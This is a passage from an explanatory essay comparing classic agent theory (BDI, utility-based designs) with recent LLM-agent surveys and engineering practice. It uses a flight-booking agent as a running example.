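    desires    ← GENERATE-OPTIONS(beliefs, intentions)
    intentions ← FILTER(beliefs, desires, intentions)
    take a step towards the intentions
```

A BDI agent keeps an intention until it achieves it, finds it impossible or adopts a more important one. Dignum and Dignum describe one that stops searching once it has checked every direct and indirect flight within a sensible corridor, so it never books a trip from Amsterdam to Paris via Rome. The basic LLM agent stores the request it receives as text and has no separate rule for when to abandon it.

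A BDI agent solves only part of the problem. If the user forgets to mention the final session, the agent has no more information than a language model does, and probably less common sense to fill the gap. Dignum and Dignum accept that omissions cause bad results in traditional agents too. An explicit goal is still easier to inspect and apply consistently.

An explicit goal is not a utility function either, so the FILTER step still needs a way to rank flights that both reach the conference. Critics from this tradition mainly want goals and commitments back in the program, and a designer could do that without specifying how much money punctuality is worth.

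### What the surveys take from older research

The surveys' introductions refer to classic research on agents, but each uses it for a limited purpose. *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI* (2025), a taxonomy of newer systems, draws on research into groups of agents. It cites Castelfranchi, whose concepts include goal delegation, in which one agent hands a goal to another, much as a user does when making a request.

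| Newer work | Classic source | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Franklin and Graesser | A definition, quoted at the start |
| Xi and colleagues | Wooldridge and Jennings | A definition and four properties of agents |
| Sumers and colleagues | Russell and Norvig | A reference for the existing field of agent design |
| Sumers and colleagues | Newell and Simon, and the Soar architecture | Production systems, kinds of memory and a decision cycle |
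| *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI* | Castelfranchi, Ferber | Concepts for cooperation and systems of several agents |

Xi and colleagues use four properties: autonomy (working without constant human direction), reactivity (responding to changes), pro-activeness (taking the initiative to reach goals) and social ability (interacting with people or other agents). An agent could have all four and still choose badly. For example, a travel-booking agent might watch for new fares, start a search without a reminder and discuss the trip with its user, but then book the most expensive seat.

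Most of these borrowings therefore help define what counts as an agent but offer little guidance on how an agent should choose its actions. CoALA is the exception, but its theory of decision-making comes from Soar. Franklin and Graesser's definition includes an agent's "own agenda", but an agent that books flights for someone else is supposed to pursue that person's agenda.

### Reinventing agents, or misdescribing them

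Critics disagree about whether LLM agents have too little connection with older theory or too much.

Botti argues that "agentic AI" is largely a new name for intelligent agents, and "multiagentic AI" for multi-agent systems. Botti cites a home energy system that IBM presents as agentic AI, in which separate agents control the thermostat, lights and appliances. Researchers had already studied such arrangements for decades, and by the 1990s they had developed formal languages in which agents could make requests and negotiate. Today's LLM agents usually exchange ordinary sentences, and Botti expects designers to rediscover the need for more precise communication as their systems grow.

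In the same article, Botti lists the textbook's agent designs and asks whether an agent built on GPT-4 might simply be a BDI loop in which a language model makes some of the decisions. A traditional BDI agent has a fixed library of plans, whereas a language model can interpret an unfamiliar instruction and work out steps for it. Botti doesn't dismiss the new technology, but complains that knowledge is being lost, because people who don't recognise an old problem won't look for its existing solutions.

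This criticism is aimed mainly at industry terminology and applies less to the surveys. Xi and colleagues trace the concept of an agent to Aristotle and Hume, and Sumers and colleagues build their whole framework on earlier research. The surveys are more open to the narrower criticism that they adopt the older definitions of an agent but mostly omit the older accounts of how different agents decide.

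Abou Ali and Dornaika (2025), in *Agentic AI*, make nearly the opposite complaint. They reviewed 90 studies from 2018 to 2025 and object to "conceptual retrofitting", their term for describing LLM agents with concepts from older, symbolic systems. Their main examples are BDI and the loop of perceiving, planning, acting and reflecting. A symbolic agent stores facts and goals in explicit structures and computes a plan from them. LangChain, a popular toolkit for LLM agents, instead links prompts in sequence, and the model generates each step with some randomness. Calling the text in those prompts "beliefs" and "intentions" can suggest guarantees that the software doesn't provide.

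For example, a BDI program stays committed to an intention until one of its conditions for dropping it applies. But an LLM agent can lose an instruction because a summary of its history omitted it, as in Du's example of the production database. Someone who assumed the agent had an intention in the BDI sense would not expect this.

The objection is weaker against concepts that don't depend on a particular mechanism. A performance measure, for example, applies equally to a logic program, a neural network and a person. Abou Ali and Dornaika assign POMDPs to the symbolic tradition, yet Zhang and colleagues use a POMDP to describe how developers train LLM agents. A POMDP specifies a problem, which a neural network can learn to solve.

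Abou Ali and Dornaika also call the mechanisms of the two traditions fundamentally incompatible, but recommend systems that combine them. LLM+P shows that different mechanisms can work together if each has a clearly defined task.

Much of the disagreement disappears if one separates the problem an agent faces from the program that solves it. Botti is right that a flight-booking agent still has to deal with uncertainty, conflicting aims and other agents, but Abou Ali and Dornaika are also right that its program may contain none of the structures older agents used for this. The distinction matters most for utility, which researchers can sometimes infer from an LLM agent's choices but a designer usually can't find in its program.

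### Why a builder might prefer a list of parts

The best defence of the surveys' lists is practical. Sumers and colleagues observe that researchers had invented their own terms for similar processes, which made agents hard to compare or to build from "clean and consistent abstractions". They direct readers who want to design agents to skip the history and theory and go to the chapters on the framework and its uses.

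Someone who builds an agent on another company's model can't rewrite how that model weighs options, but can change the memory, the tools, the prompts and the order of the steps. A list of parts covers these, while a theory of choice describes a process mostly inside the model's weights. A team can also divide the work by module and replace one module without rebuilding the others.

A case from Anthropic supports this defence. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how users of Claude Research, a system in which one agent assigns searches to several others, complained that it missed information that was easy to find. The developers couldn't tell whether the cause was poor search queries, a bad choice of sources or faulty tools, and expected utility theory would not have helped them find a broken tool. They added tracing, which records what each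 part does during a run, and could then locate and fix the failures.

But an agent can fail even when every part works. Suppose the flight-booking agent retrieves the right notes, finds every flight, reads the fares correctly and makes a valid booking, yet keeps choosing flights that save its user £20 but make them miss dinner. A trace would show each module working as designed. Developers need a statement of what the user cares about to recognise this as a failure, and a way to change how the agent weighs the fare against the dinner to correct it. A list of parts is useful for building an agent, but is not enough on its own for judging whether the agent chooses well.

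### What engineers kept and changed by 2026

Ge and colleagues reviewed 355 papers on building LLM agents and treat an agent as a software system. They define it as a computational entity that uses a language model as a central decision-making component, with no comparison to a person. They sort the research into five stages of development, which might apply to the flight-booking agent as follows:

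| Stage | What developers do | In the flight-booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Establish intended behaviour and limits | "Never spend more than £200 without asking" |
| Architecture and design | Assign responsibilities to components | The model compares flights, and ordinary code enforces the limit |
| Implementation and integration | Write the software and connect it to other services | Connect the agent to a booking site |
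| Testing and assurance | Check the behaviour and look for failures | Try fares of £199 and £201 |
| Maintenance and evolution | Fix faults and manage changes | Repeat the tests when the model or the site changes |

This keeps the language model at the centre but doesn't rely on its judgement for everything. In the example, the code would block the payment even if the model misread the limit. Dignum and Dignum suggest a similar division, in which a traditional agent is in charge, has a language model handle the practical details of complex actions, and checks the results.

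The engineering approach also changes how developers treat goals. Ge and colleagues argue that developers have to turn a user's task into requirements that also cover quality and limits. Like the textbook's performance measure, these requirements exist outside the program. Yet of the research contributions Ge and colleagues counted, the largest share concerned testing and the smallest concerned requirements, which define what the tests should check.

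Requirements, like goals, can leave trade-offs unresolved. A £199 flight that lands at midnight satisfies the spending limit, and if several flights meet every requirement, the choice among them depends on the model unless someone specifies a preference.

Engineering guidance has meanwhile returned to sorting agents by how they decide. As Ge and colleagues summarise it, a 2024 guide from Anthropic advises developers to try a single call to a model first. If that isn't enough and the steps are known, they can write a fixed workflow. If the steps depend on what the system finds along the way, a model can choose them. This classifies systems by whether the developer or the model decides the next step. It is coarser than the textbook taxonomy, which separates agents that respond by reflex, pursue a goal or weigh several outcomes, because a model that chooses its own steps might do any of these.

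Other writers keep more of the original assumptions. In their 2026 course book, van Duijn and colleagues call agents "the AI equivalent of humans acting in the world", but also divide an LLM agent into a model and a harness. They restore the reward function that Arunkumar and colleagues left out, but place it in the environment, where the agent learns from it which actions turned out well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) makes a similar separation, covering rewards with several objectives in a chapter on training agents, and context, tools, orchestration, stored state and error recovery in a chapter on the harness. Someone who read only the harness chapter could build a working agent without deciding how it should balance those objectives.

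The textbook's designs are still used alongside these newer divisions. *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (2026), which tests software for agents that work across the web, lists all four along with learning agents. It classes most LLM agents that don't learn as goal-based, and describes utility-based agents as comparing outcomes by criteria such as speed, cost and user satisfaction. The flight-booking agent would become utility-based if a developer gave it an explicit formula for those criteria and had it choose by the result.
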